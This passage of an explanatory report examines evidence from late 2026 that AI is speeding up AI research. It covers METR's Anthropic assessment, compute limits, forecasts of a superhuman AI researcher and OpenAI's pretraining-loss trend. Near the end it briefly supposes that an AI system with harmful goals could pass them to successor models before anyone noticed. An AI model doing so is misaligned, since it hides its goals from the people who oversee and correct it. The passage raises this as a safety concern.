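Even a small share of work left to people limits how much AI can speed up research. If people still have to do a tenth of the work, AI that does the rest instantly makes research only ten times as fast. OpenAI's latest data show that automation is uneven. According to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026), the company's agents complete, without human help, an estimated 79 percent of jobs that involve monitoring training runs, but only 25 percent of those that involve writing code for running and serving models. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) adds that people still set research priorities and judge which ideas to pursue.

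Scarce computing power could be a harder limit to overcome, because researchers need it to test their ideas. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, uses a simple model in which labour and experiment compute matter equally. If compute is fixed, research effort rises only as the square root of labour. This halves the effective λ, so a ratio of 1.2 becomes 0.6 and the model no longer produces a singularity. It would diverge only if the original ratio were above 2.

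The published ratios don't show how serious this problem is, because labour and compute grew together in the past. More efficient software reduces the compute each experiment needs, which would restore some of the lost feedback. That helps less if the best new algorithms work only at large scale and researchers have to test them at that scale.

Training takes time as well. Eth and Davidson considered AI systems that shorten their successors' training, but didn't suggest that this could continue indefinitely. If the generation time has a minimum, there can be no singularity (section 2), whatever the values of λ and β.

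Finally, software efficiency probably has a limit, because every program needs some computation to do useful work. Ord also doubts that even unlimited efficiency would make AI good at everything. Much recent progress comes from training on problems whose answers a computer can check, and AI might stop improving at tasks without such a check.

### A burst instead of a singularity

These limits can take effect gradually, so r may start above 1 and later fall below it. Researchers find the easiest improvements first, so β rises as software gets closer to the best possible. As AI labour becomes plentiful, compute becomes the scarce input, which lowers the effective λ.

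Suppose r starts at 1.4 and falls by 0.1 with every tenfold increase in A, which initially grows at 100 percent a year.

| A | r | Growth rate per year | Year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.4 | 100% | 0 |
| 100 | 1.2 | 398% | 2.3 |
| 10,000 | 1.0 | 631% | 3.2 |
| 1 million | 0.8 | 398% | 4.0 |
| 100 million | 0.6 | 100% | 6.4 |

If r had stayed at 1.4, A would have diverged after two and a half years. Instead, A is only about 220 at that point, and its growth rate peaks eight months later. There is never a singularity, but during the burst A grows as much in less than six and a half years as it would have in more than 18 years at the original rate.

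Davidson and Houlden estimated a 60 percent chance that a software intelligence explosion would compress more than three years of AI progress into less than one year, but only a 20 percent chance that it would compress more than ten years of progress into that time.

### What METR found at Anthropic

Until recently, outsiders had almost no direct evidence of how strong this feedback is. The best evidence so far is METR's assessment of Anthropic, which estimated that recent progress was about twice as fast as before (section 9). A small team spent eleven weeks at Anthropic, from August to October 2026, interviewing about fifteen employees and studying internal data.

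Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the estimate depends on the method of analysis. Using Anthropic's version of Epoch AI's capability index, METR estimates that Anthropic's scores have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95 percent interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other analyses of the data give estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. The estimate falls to 1.4 when METR includes models from all developers, perhaps because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, which would exaggerate its later gains.

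Mowshowitz argues that a single jump (section 9) could explain the scores of Anthropic's public models, but not once METR adds the unreleased ones.

*AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR is confident that faster growth in training compute didn't cause the acceleration. METR tentatively guesses that AI accounts for about 80 percent of the current acceleration, though other factors probably mattered more in late 2025. Anthropic redacted the reasons for this guess, and METR acknowledges that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations.

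AI progress has sped up in a similar way before, without self-improving AI as the obvious explanation. Epoch AI finds that the best scores on its index began rising 90 percent faster in April 2024, around the time developers turned to reasoning models and reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward). After the first reasoning models came out that September, the best score rose at a steady 14 points a year and didn't keep accelerating.

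### How much faster are the researchers?

Cotra, who works at METR but didn't take part in the assessment or see the unredacted version, argues that doubling the pace of progress takes far more than doubling the speed of researchers. Progress comes partly from larger training runs and partly from better software. If training compute keeps growing at the same rate, software has to improve about two to three times as fast to double the overall pace. Under Cotra's assumption that labour and experiment compute matter equally, this requires four to nine times as much labour.

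The figure then rises further, because faster research uses up the easy ideas sooner. Cotra roughly estimates that AI now makes Anthropic's researchers about ten times as productive, close to the twelvefold gain that staff report informally. The agreement is encouraging, but staff may overestimate how much AI helps them, and Cotra's estimate would be much lower if labour mattered more than compute.

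Because easy ideas run out, as Cotra points out, AI has to help more and more just to keep progress at double the old pace. So AI's contribution can grow every month without any further acceleration.

Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, divides the feedback loop into three links that closely match the parts of the model above. Better AI has to supply more research labour, the extra labour has to produce more research despite limited compute, and the extra research has to produce better AI even though ideas get harder to find.

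Davidson thinks the link from better AI to more labour is much stronger than he had believed. He has become only slightly more optimistic about compute. Progress doubled without a matching acceleration in compute, which counts against the view that extra labour barely helps. But it doesn't test the more moderate view that compute will cap the speed-up at several times today's pace. He also thinks research may yield slightly more progress than he expected, since some of the recent acceleration apparently came from other causes. Overall, he thinks an intelligence explosion is more likely than he did before, but writes that it "could still go either way".

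### Forecasts for 2027

The AI Futures Project reacted more strongly. Its *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) calculates from METR's figures that AI alone is speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7, which is five months ahead of the *AI 2027* scenario. All the group's forecasters now expect a superhuman AI researcher in 2027, unless companies deliberately slow down. They define this as AI so capable that a company would rather rely on it alone than on the best human researchers without AI. Less than three months earlier, the most bullish of them had given it a 50 percent chance of arriving before 2029.

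Several of the group's methods don't assume a singularity, or even any further acceleration. One extends the recent rise in AI's research judgment in a straight line and predicts a superhuman AI researcher between July and September 2027. Another extends researchers' reports of how much AI helps them and predicts one in mid-2028. These forecasts could be right even if λ is below β.

The group's full model, which does include feedback, gives a median of February 2027 when restricted to simulated runs that match the 1.7-fold speed-up. This restriction weakens the forecast, because even the most aggressive version of the model had given less than a 4 percent chance of so large a speed-up by November 2026. The forecast therefore rests on a small and unusual share of the model's runs. If the model missed the speed-up because its equations are wrong, selecting the runs that match won't correct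 them. Lifland and colleagues looked for the cause of the error but reached no strong conclusion.

Others who took METR's findings seriously were more cautious. *Quickly, There's No Time* (Mowshowitz, 2026) puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50 percent.

### A sevenfold change in pretraining loss

Later in November, OpenAI published a different kind of evidence, its record of pretraining loss, in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026). Pretraining loss measures how badly a model predicts text before any further training. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra and Denain (2026) fitted two straight lines to the losses of 13 models released since 2022, all tested on the same sample of OpenAI's own code. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year afterwards, 7.1 times as fast.

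This striking change has a plausible explanation that doesn't involve a feedback loop. gw (2026) notes in *gw's Shortform* that OpenAI had struggled for two years to scale up pretraining. Its president, Greg Brockman, described the model it finished around March 2026 as two years of research coming to fruition at once. Once OpenAI had solved its problems, it could also use computing power that had built up in the meantime. If this explanation is right, OpenAI was catching up, and the steep line should flatten once it has caught up.

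Loss also leaves out much of what makes a model capable. Kaplan stresses in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that loss doesn't depend on reinforcement learning, the stage in which models learn to solve science problems and write code. Broad capability indices show no matching break. METR's hypothesis to explain the gap, according to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), is that models may differ in how well they use longer outputs.

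Loss can't show a singularity directly. No model can predict text perfectly, so loss has a floor, and a falling loss curve must eventually level off.

### Naam's objection

In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the technology writer Ramez Naam (2026) argues that the forecasts rest on benchmarks that greatly overstate what AI can do in real research. He compares the benchmarks with data from inside OpenAI and Google. At an 80 percent success rate, time horizons estimated from benchmark scores are 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal horizon for the same models, and 41 times as long as Google's. For the best models available at the start of September, benchmarks implied a horizon of 26.7 hours, 133 times OpenAI's figure, which works out to about 12 minutes.

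Naam also finds that OpenAI's internal horizon at 80 percent success grew far more slowly from June to October than the forecasts implied. The choice of success rate may explain much of the gap. EconoTimes reports that OpenAI's agents completed 46 percent of two-to-four-hour tasks in October, up from 23 percent in March, and 35 percent of four-to-eight-hour tasks, up from 13 percent. Putting these figures into METR's success curve (section 5) gives a rough 50 percent horizon of 51 minutes in March and 2.2 hours in October, a doubling time of about five months. The 80 percent horizon on the same curve rises only from about 13 to 16 minutes.

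So the agents seem to be improving at long tasks much faster than they are becoming reliable at short ones. This calculation uses only two groups of tasks, and researchers may have given the agents harder tasks as the agents improved, so the exact figures deserve little weight.

Naam's objection is strong against anyone who treats a benchmark horizon as the length of job a company can safely hand over to an agent. If removing people from research requires high reliability, full automation could take much longer than the trends suggest. But the data don't contradict METR's finding that progress has become faster. People can check an agent's work and try again, so an agent that often fails may still save them a lot of time. Naam had no comparable data from Anthropic and criticises the company for not publishing any.

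### Faster, self-accelerating or diverging?

People often treat the late 2026 evidence as support for a single claim, but three different claims are involved.

Anthropic's internal scores and OpenAI's loss data are good evidence that progress has sped up. How much it has sped up depends heavily on the measure, and a change inside one company may not represent the whole field.

Progress is accelerating by itself only if AI is causing the speed-up and the speed-up grows as AI improves, even without faster growth in compute. METR's tentative 80 percent guess supports the first condition. The second remains open because the Anthropic scores and the loss data each show only one change of pace.

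The research model can also produce a doubled pace when r is below 1. When people do all the research and their number grows at a steady rate, the growth rate of A settles at λ/β times that rate (section 7). If AI takes over and its computing power grows at the same rate as the human workforce did, the growth rate of A rises by a factor of β/(β − λ) and then stays there. With λ/β = 0.5, that factor is 2. Automation at Anthropic is only partial, so this isn't an estimate of its returns, but it shows why we can't determine from one doubling whether r is above or below 1.

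The evidence doesn't show that progress is heading for a divergence. A divergence would require λ to stay above β at levels of efficiency nobody has reached, and generation times to shrink towards zero. METR saw no sign of significant bottlenecks over the next twelve months, which is relevant to forecasts for 2027 but can't establish either condition.

### Why growth without a singularity can still be dangerous

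The factor β/(β − λ) can be large even when the model never diverges. With λ = 0.75, it is 2.5 for β = 1.25 but 16 for β = 0.8. An AI industry just below the threshold could therefore end up growing exponentially at sixteen times its old rate, if none of the other limits slowed it first.

Ord gives the simpler example of AI research that follows its old path ten times as fast. The curve keeps its shape, but a decade of progress takes a year. Safety research, company decisions and new laws might not speed up nearly as much. Each new model could also improve on the last by much more than before, leaving society less chance to learn from the failures of intermediate systems.

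A company three months behind the leader would be behind by progress that used to take two and a half years, which could make the lead permanent. An AI system with harmful goals that helped build its successors could also pass those goals on through many generations before anyone noticed.

Anthropic's safety policy reflects this concern with speed by setting a threshold for "dramatically accelerated progress". The company meets it when capabilities advance at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to research, and AI is a plausible cause. Anthropic said in a filing for its stock market listing that it might soon meet the threshold. Cotra reads METR's report as showing that the company already has.
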